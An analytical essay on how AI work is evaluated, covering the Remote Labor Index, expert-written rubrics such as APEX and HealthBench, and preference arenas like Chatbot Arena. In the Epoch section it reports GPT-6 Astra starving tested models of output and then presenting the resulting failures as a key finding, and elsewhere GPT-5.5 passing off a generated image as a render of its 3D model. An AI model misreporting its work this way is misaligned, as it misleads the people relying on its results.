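*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, collects 240 projects in areas such as architecture, video animation, product design and game development. Most are samples of past work on real jobs, which the researchers bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each project comes with the brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The professionals spent an average of 28.9 hours on a project, and the average price was about $630.

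Graders see the brief and both deliverables, and they know which one is the professional's. They give the AI's work one of three marks:

1. It doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the professional's work, or is so much worse that a reasonable client would reject it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It also exceeds the professional's work in overall quality.

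Three people grade each deliverable independently, and the majority decides. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects that get a 2 or a 3. If the professional's version has minor flaws, graders are supposed to forgive similar flaws in the AI's.

When the index was released in October 2025, the AI agent Manus had the highest automation rate, at 2.5%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the highest rate at 15.8%. The November figures in the table come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its newest model.

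| Reported | System | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

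Part of the rise comes from giving the models more time and better tools. Brand and Burnham report that the first systems had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticized each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget had also grown from $30 per project to $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5. But Brand and Burnham add that the researchers had already improved the software and extended the time limit before testing Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only about 4%. Improvements in the models themselves must therefore account for much of the later rise.

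Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a deliverable passed, compared with GDPval's 71%. High agreement is expected when almost everything fails. Two people who each passed a random 3% of deliverables would agree 94% of the time. When the same project's graders compared two AI deliverables with each other, with a tie as the third option, they gave the same verdict only 56.9% of the time, where chance would give about 33%. Most disagreements were between a preference and a tie, and graders rarely preferred opposite deliverables.

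The researchers did check the verdicts in other ways. They reviewed every pass themselves, which was feasible because there were so few. Two of them also re-graded a random comparison from each of 50 projects and found no case in which graders had wrongly failed the AI. A sample of that size still allows for wrongful failures in up to 5.8% of comparisons, at 95% confidence. That upper limit is low by most standards, but it is more than twice the best automation rate at the time.

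### Why the same model can score 71% and 2.5%

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval, counting ties, and 2.5% on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard. The effort settings differed, but not by enough to explain the gap. Both benchmarks have people judge a model's deliverable against one professional's.

The most important difference is the kind of work. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, typically delivered as text or Office files. The Remote Labor Index consists mainly of projects such as 3D modeling, animation and floor plans, at which AI models have been much weaker. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded content writing because AI could already do many of the projects in that category. That was a reasonable way to make the test informative, but it means that the choice of projects created some of the gap.

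Brand and Burnham also point to the length of the projects, which take people about four times as long as GDPval's tasks. This explanation now looks weaker. Models did best on GDPval tasks of under two hours and worse on longer ones, but when the Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by how long they had taken a person, the success rate was flat or slightly higher for the longer ones. A model may fail to transcribe a piece of music that a professional could transcribe quickly, even if it can produce in minutes digital art that would take a person hours.

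The wording of the question probably matters less, and may even have the opposite effect. A GDPval deliverable loses if it is slightly worse than the professional's. Nearly half of the second ratings of GPT-5's losses were "acceptable but subpar", and some of that work might satisfy a reasonable client. It might still fail the index, because a pass also requires meeting the brief as well as the professional did.

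Knowing which deliverable is the professional's could make the index's graders harsher, but it can't explain most of the early failures. Mazeika and colleagues found that 17.6% of AI deliverables had corrupted or unusable files and 35.7% were incomplete. One video ran for eight seconds when the brief asked for eight minutes, and blinded graders would have rejected it too.

### Why plain faults rule out a recognition limit

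If graders can point to a missing file or a malformed 3D model, they haven't reached the limit of what they can recognize. Scores on the Remote Labor Index were low in 2025 because the work was bad, and the graders could explain what was wrong with it.

The faults have become harder to find. One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Claude Fable 5's design was far better than those of earlier models, but close inspection showed that the prongs holding the stone were crude. In a bathroom project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator instead of rendered from its own 3D model. A grader had to open the 3D model to discover that it was untextured and malformed.

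In 2025, graders spent an average of 11.4 minutes comparing an AI deliverable with the professional's, and they could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as deliverables became more complex, and thought that more experienced graders with more time could counter this. If graders kept to the original 20-minute limit while the work improved, they could start to pass deliverables whose faults they would have found in an hour. The score would then be too high because the graders were rushed, not because they were unable to recognize quality.

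Experts were still finding faults in the newest models' work in November 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for its employees. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. These faults are subtler than a corrupted file, but people who knew the work well could still see them.

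The argument applies to each deliverable separately. Claude Fable 5.2 passed on about two-fifths of the freelance projects, and some of those deliverables may be better than the graders can appreciate. The automation rate wouldn't show this. If an AI's floor plan is better than the architect's but a grader thinks the two are equally good, the plan gets a 2 and passes. A model could score 100% with graders who never recognized anything above the professional's level. The same is true of GDPval's wins plus ties, if graders who see no difference call a tie. On either measure, better work would lose points only if graders thought it was worse than the professional's.

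### What beating one professional's version can show

A comparison with a professional's own work can show that a model's work is as good as what a client could get by hiring someone. To judge this, graders only have to recognize work at about their own level, which they have years of practice doing. However, the reference is only one person's version, and another lawyer might have written a better or worse lease memo.

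How far a model is beyond parity is much harder to tell. As a rough guide, suppose that professionals' versions of a task vary in quality and that a client commissions several and keeps the best. The best of n versions will beat one more professional's version with probability

n / (n + 1).

The best of two professionals' versions beats another professional's version 67% of the time, the best of ten 91%, and the best of a hundred 99%. If graders get 18% of comparisons wrong, those figures become 61%, 76% and 81%. With that error rate, the best of three versions would score about the same as GPT-5.2 Pro's 67% (counting ties as half), which is a real but modest advantage. Going from the best of ten to the best of a hundred would add only about five points, and no further improvement could raise the score above 82%.

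## Grading against criteria written by experts

A rubric grades a model's work against a list of requirements instead of a professional's version. The model's score can keep rising until its work meets every requirement, even after the work is better than any one professional would have produced. The highest quality a rubric can measure depends on what the experts who wrote it knew and thought to include.

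### How experts write and score a rubric

*The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes how experts write criteria at Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to build tests and training data for AI. The index, called APEX, covers investment banking, management consulting, law and primary care medicine. Experts had to pass an interview and then a paid test in which they spent an hour or two writing tasks and rubrics. Each expert based tasks on their own daily work, and a reviewer approved them or sent them back. The expert then wrote the criteria, about 15 per task on average, and a reviewer checked those too. Each criterion is a short statement about the response that is either true or false. A model attempts each task eight times, and its score is the average share of criteria it meets.

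One published task concerns TPG, a private equity firm considering buying a European distributor of heating and air-conditioning supplies. The model gets a spreadsheet of projections and must raise payroll growth from 5% to 7% a year, then calculate what the investors would earn if TPG sold the company in 2028 or in 2029. The task calls for five figures for each sale date, and the rubric has one criterion for each figure, ten in all. For example, the expected annual return for the 2028 sale is 29.79%, and any answer from 29.49% to 30.09% meets that criterion. A response with eight of the ten figures in range scores 80%.

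HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, adds weights. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares it with a Chinese counterpart, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 for each. A criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and an AI model decides which ones a response meets. The score is

points from all criteria met / total of the positive points.

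Suppose a parent asks about a newborn's fever, and the rubric gives 10 points for sending them to a doctor at once, gives 5 for asking about other symptoms, and subtracts 8 for suggesting aspirin. A response that only sends them to a doctor at once and suggests aspirin scores 2 out of a possible 15, or 13%.

Experts marking criteria like these make fewer errors than GDPval's graders did. Three experts marked the same 1,687 criteria for *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a later Mercor test, and agreed 92.8% of the time. That puts each expert's error rate near 4%, compared with 18% for GDPval's graders.

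### Merits nobody listed and methods nobody expected

An expert writing a rubric has to think of a good argument before seeing it in anyone's work. If Christiano is right that checking an answer is easier than producing one, grading with a rubric loses part of that advantage, because listing everything an excellent answer should contain is a good part of producing it.

The rubric for the TPG task leaves out a risk that matters to the client. By the rubric's own figures, about 74% of the value gained in the 2028 sale comes from selling at a higher multiple of earnings than TPG paid, and only about 18% from growth in the earnings themselves. An analyst who warned that the deal depends mostly on a later buyer paying a higher multiple would be telling TPG something it badly needs to know, but would earn no points for it. APEX-Accounting excludes such unrequested advice by rule, since Benchek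 and colleagues allow criteria to grade only what the prompt asks for. The rule is fair to models, which can't guess at unstated demands, but it also means a response can't raise its score by offering anything useful beyond the request.

The opposite fault is a criterion that fails good work for using a different method. TPG's request avoids this by prescribing the method. It specifies the order of payments, the 8% return that investors receive first, and the manager's 20% share of the profit, so only one set of numbers can be right. As a result, the task doesn't test whether a model would choose a sensible method.

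Most professional requests leave the method open, so experts writing criteria can mistake details of their own solution for requirements. *Rubricon* (2026), a project on generating rubrics automatically, tried comparing each response with an expert's reference answer and turning the differences into new criteria. These criteria treated incidental details of the expert's answer as requirements, so they could penalize responses that were valid but different. An expert writing criteria from memory of their own solution could easily do the same. Benchek and colleagues guard against this by grading only the final answer, which works well for an account balance but less well for a legal argument, where the reasoning is the work being graded.

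Gaps are also hard to spot by reading a rubric on its own. *RubricCraft* (2026) gives the invented example of a request to add a column of totals to one sheet of a workbook and leave the other sheets unchanged. The rubric checks that the column is there, the sums are correct and the other sheets are unchanged, and it looks complete. But an attempt that enters formulas gets full marks, and so does one that pastes in the same sums as fixed numbers, which will be wrong as soon as somebody edits a monthly figure. A third attempt restyles a header on another sheet, and it is unclear whether that counts as a change. An author who sees all three attempts can repair the rubric. To repair a rubric for work better than any expert's, the author would need examples of such work and would have to recognize what was good about them.

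### Audits of medical rubrics

*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026), the largest relevant audit, examined HealthBench Professional, a newer OpenAI test based on real chats with clinicians. The test has 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria written by physicians. Five AI models checked for eight kinds of defect. By majority vote, they flagged 55.9% of the criteria as "misaligned or rigid" and found that 89.1% of the conversations lacked a criterion for something the request implied.

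Those figures are weak evidence against the criteria. The rigid category includes criteria that would fail a valid alternative, which *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes as demanding a particular tool, method or format when several would do. But it also includes criteria that grade the wrong thing or assume facts not in the request, and Dixit and Hosseini don't report the two groups separately. Missing criteria are also unsurprising in a test with about two criteria per conversation. Worse, the five AI judges barely agreed on which items were defective, and no clinician checked their flags. The judges' agreement averaged between 0.08 and 0.30, depending on the defect, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

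The same study's scoring experiment is more solid. Many criteria award their points for "at least one of the following", and in 52 of the 219 such criteria that the researchers could split, the response met exactly one of the options and got full credit. A response that covered every option would have scored no higher. Dixit and Hosseini split these criteria into separately scored items and had the same grader rescore the same responses. Scores fell by roughly 8 to 16 points on the affected conversations, but the ranking of six models didn't change. They add that "at least one" may be what the physician intended.

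An audit of another test, the AI agent benchmark *Claw-Eval* (2026), was much more favorable. Two auditors per task judged that the vast majority of the sampled rubrics measured the right thing and covered the key conditions for success. But that standard is easier to meet than covering everything a request implies, and the audit was part of the benchmark's own paper. So nobody has a trustworthy estimate of how often rubrics measure the wrong thing or leave out something important. These audits also could not have found a merit that no auditor had thought of.

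### When physicians could no longer improve the answers

OpenAI also tested physicians on HealthBench. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians who wrote answers without AI scored lowest. Physicians who edited answers from the September 2024 models improved them. By April 2025, editing no longer helped, and GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than the physicians.

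Doctors could probably still have found fault with the newer answers. On the full test o3 scored 60%, against 32% for GPT-4o from August 2024, so a large share of the points was still available under criteria that other physicians had written. The editors either didn't think of the changes that would have earned those points or made changes that no criterion rewarded. For example, a doctor who cuts a rambling answer to the three sentences a frightened patient needs may delete details that two criteria reward, and so lose points.

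OpenAI cautions that doctors don't normally write chat replies, so the test may favor the models' style of answering. On this test, doctors could no longer raise the scores of the newest models' answers by editing them. But the edits were scored with a rubric and not by another physician, so the experiment didn't test whether doctors could tell a better answer from a worse one, which is the ability that matters most for expert grading.

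The rubric still separated models that performed above the physicians' level. OpenAI's later figures, given as percentages, include results for two subsets of the test, one with especially difficult conversations and one that uses only criteria validated by at least two physicians.

| Model | Full HealthBench | Difficult conversations | Criteria validated by two or more physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
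| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |

GPT-5 leads GPT-4o by 35 points on the full HealthBench test but by only 7 on the validated criteria, where GPT-4o already scores close to the maximum. Most of the difference therefore comes from criteria outside the validated set. According to *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), about 86% of HealthBench's criteria are specific to one question, and the rest are drawn from 34 shared ones. A question-specific criterion may reflect something that only a good specialist would mention, or one doctor's habits. The validated criteria are also more general and so probably easier to meet, which accounts for some of the gap.

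In 2026 OpenAI ran a similar comparison on HealthBench Professional. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, in Becker's Physician Leadership, reports that physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical staff. About a third of the conversations came from physicians deliberately looking for the models' weak points, which should have favored the physicians if it favored either side.

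OpenAI did well on a test it built, which is a reason for some caution, but the physicians' score is more interesting. Doctors with no time limit earned less than half the points on rubrics written by other doctors. Either the rubrics combine more good judgment than one doctor brings to one answer, or they contain many requirements that a competent doctor could reasonably ignore. Dixit and Hosseini's judges often flagged these same criteria as misaligned or rigid, so the second explanation deserves some weight.

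### A perfect score in accounting

Mercor's accounting study has the most lopsided result of this kind. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) hired 12 licensed accountants with an average of five and a half years' experience to work through simplified versions of four APEX-Accounting tasks. They had to find the right month-end numbers in a company's files and submit a table of results. Most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. The accountants met about 37% of the criteria on average, with scores from zero to around 90%. Claude Opus 5 made 20 attempts, finished each in under ten minutes and scored 100% every time.

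Human scores were low, as the accountants who wrote the tasks had expected. They had predicted 30% for a junior accountant and 55% for a mid-level one.

Experts can write criteria for tasks they might not complete without error, partly because they planted the difficulties themselves. Each company in APEX-Accounting is fictional, and its designers kept a register of every contradiction they hid in the files. A designer who puts a duplicated invoice in a folder knows it is there, even if they aren't good at finding duplicated invoices. Difficulties also compound, because one overlooked number can make several later ones wrong. An accountant who catches each of six hidden contradictions 85% of the time will catch all six on only about 38% of attempts.

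A rubric can also contain more than any one of its writers would have produced alone in an afternoon, because many experts can spend many hours on it. Benchek and colleagues used 42 experts, about 14 for each fictional company, and Barton writes that some tasks now take many experts working together for tens of hours. If each of 14 experts had a 20% chance of thinking of a particular requirement, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of them would think of it. Graders can use the finished rubric to mark work that is better than the experts' own without having to recognize superior quality, since they only have to check whether a figure matches.

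The baseline limit still applies. Every APEX-Accounting task comes with a "golden response" that scores 100% by definition, and Claude Opus 5 has matched that standard on these four tasks, so they can't measure any further improvement. Mercor originally planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the models scored perfectly by themselves, so no accountant could add anything measurable. The 20 perfect attempts are also weaker evidence of reliability than they sound. Even if the attempts were independent, a model that failed 14% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding on all 20.

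Models still score far below the maximum on the unsimplified benchmark. In July 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria, and no model met every criterion in all eight attempts on more than 2.6% of the tasks. Expert-written rubrics can evidently measure performance well above the level of an individual professional, provided that somebody pays for the experts' time.

Mercor sells evaluation data, so it gains when tests like this look both realistic and hard to build. Barton acknowledges that the tasks reward close attention to files and instructions, where models are strongest, and that there were no colleagues to ask or clients to talk to. The result is good evidence that models do this kind of work better than these accountants, but much weaker evidence about accounting as a job.

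### Epoch AI's standard for its own employees

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results against Epoch's requirements for employees. A score of 100% means that Epoch would be content to hand the task over to the model.

In October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues call this a failed task, because a manager would have rejected or revised every one of those submissions if a person had handed it in. The requirements the models met may also have been the easier ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the models it was testing to so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those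 models could do.

No model met the employee standard on any task in Hong's November test, but two Claude models analyzed a data center at the level Epoch would expect of a contractor. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index of benchmark results.

"Any task" needs a qualification, because Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task before publishing in October. They did so because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can already do is reasonable if the aim is to track what remains. But it lowers the average, and it ends the record for that task just when a model's charts might have started to surpass the staff's.

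A standard written inside one organization may also reward familiarity with that organization. For one task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean one. The designer had presumably spent months learning what colleagues like. An excellent newspaper designer given the same brief might lose points for choices that the newspaper's readers would prefer.

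House style doesn't explain the whole shortfall. A chart too crowded to get its point across would be a poor chart at a newspaper too, and mistaking a setup error for a discovery has nothing to do with style. Picking up a house style from examples is also part of most jobs. The contractor result suggests that the employee standard includes something beyond general competence, but it can't show how much of that is taste and how much is quality. Epoch could find out by giving outside professionals the same brief and examples, then having its staff grade all the work blind. If experienced outsiders also stalled around 80%, the top of the scale would mostly measure familiarity.

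The accounting and Epoch results are compatible because Mercor's simplified tasks have predetermined answers, while Epoch's tasks often require deciding what is worth finding out.

Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* argues more generally for relying on standards that people already apply to each other. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions, and the essay proposes extending the idea to conference prizes and law reviews. Such standards have been used for years, and nobody designed them to make a model look good or bad. However, they have been tested only on work that people produced, so there is little evidence of how well they would apply to anything better.

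### Who can write the hardest items

If good rubrics take so many expert hours, the supply of experts may become the limit. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that it already is. In their model, the power of a test item to tell the best AI systems apart is

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z),

where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the best systems, and z is how far the item has leaked or developers have tuned their systems to it. The function φ is a hump with its peak at zero. An item is therefore most useful when it is about as hard as the best systems can manage, and it becomes useless as they pass it. Test-writers have to keep producing harder items, and Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of each one rises ever more steeply with difficulty.

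Independent evidence supports the claim that tests become less useful over time. The EvalEval Coalition (2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks from developers' technical reports and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, meaning that the top models scored near the maximum and had become statistically hard to tell apart.

The claim that authors are scarce is much less well supported. Esposito and Zhang argue that the hardest items need people who combine deep knowledge of a field, judgment that can't be reduced to rules, a sense of how AI systems fail, and skill in designing tests. They call this group the "evaluative 1%", but they didn't measure its size. Their evidence is pay data for more than a thousand professionals at micro1, a company that recruits experts for AI training and evaluation. These professionals earned about 15 to 25% more per hour there than in their main jobs,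 and the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest.

The pay figures are consistent with the steep cost curve but don't establish it. Harder tasks would be expected to pay more whether or not experts are running out. The data also cover training and evaluation work in general, and don't measure whether a worker's items could distinguish between strong models. Esposito is also micro1's chief economist, and the company benefits if customers believe that such experts are rare.

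APEX-Accounting is some evidence against the strong version of the argument. The accountants who wrote its tasks were experienced, with a median of 11 years in the field, but they were hardly a one-in-a-hundred elite. By dividing up the work and planting traps, they wrote tasks on which the best model met little more than half the criteria. A team can also combine knowledge of a field, machine learning, statistics and software operations. One person almost never has all four, according to *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026).

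Teams help most when an item is hard because there are many things to get right, and least when experts dispute the answer itself. Items of the second kind, such as how a legal doctrine applies to facts with no precedent, are central to Esposito and Zhang's argument. A law firm could put 14 partners on that question and still end up with a rubric that rewards the majority's opinion. To measure the shortage directly, a company would have to record how long experts of different standing take to write an item that the best current model fails and that other experts accept as fair. Mercor and micro1 are well placed to publish those figures, though both have a commercial reason to make expert judgment look scarce.

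## Preference arenas where users and experts vote

In preference arenas, people vote between anonymous answers from two models. These arenas have no top score, so no baseline limits how high a model's rating can go. But the ratings can only reflect differences that voters notice, and many voters have never done the work they are judging.

### From an anonymous pair to a rating

The best-known arena started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Visitors ask two unnamed models whatever they like and can continue the conversation before voting for one answer, calling a tie or marking both as bad (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It had about 240,000 votes by January 2024, and Arena put the total above 82 million in June 2026.

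The site then fits the Bradley–Terry ratings that best predict the votes. Rearranging the Bradley–Terry formula gives the gap D, in points, between two models when the better one wins a share p of their votes:

D = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)).

A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

### How weak recognition compresses the ratings

Suppose one model's answer is always better, but voters notice this in only half of the pairs and guess in the rest. They pick the better answer every time they notice and half the time they guess, so it wins 75% of the votes. The rating gap is then 191 points, however much better the model is.

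| Share of pairs in which voters notice the better answer | Votes for the better model | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 35 |
| 20% | 60% | 70 |
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 90% | 95% | 512 |

More votes make the estimate of the gap between two models more precise, but they don't widen the gap. They do help rank the models, since about 400 votes are enough to distinguish a 55% preference from an even split. An arena can therefore rank models correctly even when most of its voters are guessing.

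Chiang and colleagues found an apparent case of compression. They randomly sampled votes between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models, and had graduate students judge the same answers blind. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each pair. Against Llama 2 13B, GPT-4 Turbo won 81% of the time with the site's users, but 89% and 87% with the two students. These win rates correspond to rating gaps of about 250 points for the users and 330 to 370 for the students. The researchers attribute most of the difference to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

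They also report that users agreed with the students 73% to 83% of the time, and that the students agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. As with GDPval's weaker models, much of this agreement could be chance, because both groups usually preferred GPT-4 Turbo. Ignoring ties, a user and a student who voted at random, but chose GPT-4 Turbo as often as their groups did, would agree on about 75% of the Llama pairs. One student agreed with the users on 73% of those pairs.

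### Why the top rating can keep climbing

Compression limits each gap, but Bradley–Terry ratings add the gaps together. Suppose an arena has five models, each better than the one before, and matches only neighbors. If voters notice the better answer half the time and guess otherwise, each step adds 191 points, and the newest model ends up 763 points above the oldest. The formula predicts that the newest would win 99% of direct votes against the oldest. It might win only 75%, if voters found that difference no easier to notice than the difference between neighbors.

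Votes between distant models narrow the spread of ratings. With three models and equal numbers of votes on every pair, the best fit puts the newest 263 points above the oldest, compared with 382 when voters compare only neighboring models. The gap is still more than 191, so a new model can raise the top rating even if voters are no better at recognizing quality than before. Chiang and colleagues concentrate votes on closely matched models, which brings the real arena closer to the case where voters compare only neighbors.

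Arena's top scores would stop rising once no voter could tell the newest model from its predecessor. The rise would probably slow first, because some voters notice improvements that others miss. If one voter in five sees the improvement and the others guess, the new model still scores 70 points above its predecessor. Top scores were still rising in 2026, so at least some voters see something they prefer in each new leader, which could be better advice or a more appealing way of writing.

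### Researchers and clinicians as voters

Voters who know the subject should notice more. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents an arena for questions about scientific literature, where both models answer from the same retrieved papers and cite them. The arena's first phase involved 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour's training. It has since opened to the wider research community and gathered 20,832 votes.

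Voters called a tie 8% of the time and rejected both answers 3% of the time. When a second researcher from a closely related field judged the same pairs, the two agreed on 82% of them. That agreement implies an error rate near 10% by the formula used for GDPval, so even a model that was always better could lead by only about 380 points.

Researchers who judged the same pair again at least two weeks later gave the same verdict 94% of the time. If researchers disagreed with each other only because of random slips, they would agree with themselves no more often than with a colleague. Some may have remembered their first vote, but if not, most of the disagreement between researchers comes from lasting differences in what they know or value, which asking the same person twice can't average out.

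These voters did notice irrelevant citations, which general users seem to miss. Zhao and colleagues used an AI model to check whether each citation supported the answer. The researchers who voted favored answers with supporting citations and marked down answers with irrelevant or contradictory ones. In Search Arena, a general-purpose site, users favored answers with irrelevant citations almost as much as answers with supporting ones.

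*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arena for medicine. By November 2025, 357 clinicians with verified credentials had cast 1,571 votes on 12 models. Most had at least five years of licensed experience. Clinicians voted on answers to their own questions, so the votes don't show how often two clinicians would agree. They gave written reasons for only 153 votes, praising depth and detail in about a third of them and mentioning accuracy in about a fifth.

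Accuracy may have mattered more than that, since people may not bother to mention it when both answers look correct. But a larger project gives some reason to worry. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues collected 18,685 blind preferences from 736 clinicians, who also rated answers from −2 to +2 for qualities such as accuracy and harmfulness. Models that clinicians often preferred still received negative scores on both at substantial rates.

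The clinicians could recognize these failures when a rating scale covered harmful content, but a preference vote doesn't record them. If one answer gives a dangerous dose and the other is useless, a clinician can reasonably prefer either, and the winner's rating goes up.

### Expert prompts and expert voters

LMArena launched its expert ranking in November 2025. The site doesn't check voters' qualifications. It defines its expert and occupational rankings by the prompts they include, so a legal ranking, for example, uses votes on prompts associated with legal work.

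Limiting the prompts to expert ones makes a large difference to scores. In data from December 2025, LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* showed Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 nearly tied on general prompts, at 1460 and 1465. On expert prompts they scored 1545 and 1440, and a 105-point lead means winning about 65% of votes. Models that reason at length before answering gained a median of 15 points on expert prompts, while other models lost a median of 9.

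LMArena attributes the wider gap to experts' higher standards. Harder prompts could explain it equally well, because they give a weak model more room to fail. When the prompt asks for a film recommendation, both models may give a good one, and an expert voter would notice nothing that other voters would miss.

Scale AI's arena comes closer to separating the two explanations, because the company knows its voters' job titles. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, analyzed 108,176 comparisons and found that profession affected which models people preferred, even after controlling for topic. In 32,535 comparisons on coding tasks, software engineers rated the Claude 4.5 models noticeably higher than other people did. But Gu and colleagues found that specialists ask harder questions within their own field, so controlling for topic doesn't fully control for difficulty.

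The cleanest way to compare experts with ordinary annotators is to have both judge the same answers. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) reanalyzed a dataset in which two screened experts and two crowdworkers had judged each pair of answers. On the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Both groups still ranked the six models in the same order.

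Jha warns against taking much comfort from that. Switching from crowd to expert voters typically moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points, less than the gap between most of the six models. If 20 models were evenly spaced over the same range, the switch would almost certainly change at least one model's rank. Models at the top of a large arena are even closer together, so the choice of voters can decide which model ranks first. The two experts judging each pair also gave different verdicts about half the time.

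### Whether voters still tell the best models apart

If models were passing the limit of what their voters can recognize, ties should become more common near the top of the rankings. But ties are hard to interpret, because two models that both give the correct capital of France will tie even if one is better at law. Arenas usually adjust both models' ratings after a draw, a practice that *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reconsiders.

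*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that hadn't changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed flat. The stronger model's share of decisive votes was also flat in 2024, so voters became neither better nor worse at telling the two models apart. The share of "both are bad" votes rose even among the same voters over time, which suggests that people's standards went up as better models appeared.

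Across the whole site, voters' standards rose about as much as the models improved. The average model's rating rose by 245 points, but the share of votes rejecting both answers went from 19.4% in the first month to 20.6% in the last.

Later data show rejections falling. In the talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Gostev (2026) used Arena's data to look only at votes between the 25 best models of the time. Voters rejected both answers in 17% to 20% of cases before reasoning models arrived, in about 12% after OpenAI's o1, and in about 9% most recently. On expert software prompts, the rate fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in early 2026. It improved less in medicine, finance and law.

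If standards kept rising after 2024, the models improved by more than Gostev's figures suggest. But rejections would also fall if the remaining faults had become harder to see. A lawyer who in 2024 rejected memos for inventing cases might now accept a memo that cites real cases but misreads one of them. The figures don't show whether faults became rarer or just harder to see, or whether ties among the top models have become more common.

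Two other studies suggest that people struggle to separate leading models on some kinds of work. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), people scored open-ended answers from six domains against expert references. The scores for every pair of models in the top group were statistically equivalent, to within five percentage points. Because the graders had references, these models may have reached the baseline limit rather than the graders' own limit. For creative writing, *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) warns that when agreement is close to chance, a majority vote depends heavily on who took part.

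### Length, formatting and style control

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or looks better organized. Arenas try to estimate this with style control, which adds measurable features of each answer to the Bradley–Terry model. On a logarithmic scale, the odds that model i beats model j become

log odds = (β_i − β_j) + γ · (z_i − z_j).

Here β is a model's strength, z lists features such as length, headings and bold text, and γ is the weight voters give to each feature. The same votes determine both β and γ. The adjusted ratings estimate how often each model would win if the two answers had the same length and formatting.

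In MedArena, the preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. Length had no clear effect after controlling for the other features, but bold text helped an answer and lists slightly hurt it. Controlling for style moved Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from first place to third and Gemini 2.5 Pro from second to first.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the rankings are stable because the ratings before and after correlate at 0.96. The gaps between models changed more than their order did. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's rating dropped from 1139 to 1093 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 882 to 932, which cut the gap between them from 257 points to 161. Formatting may therefore explain more than a third of the original gap. With so few votes, each rating is uncertain by around 50 points, so the true share could be much smaller or larger.

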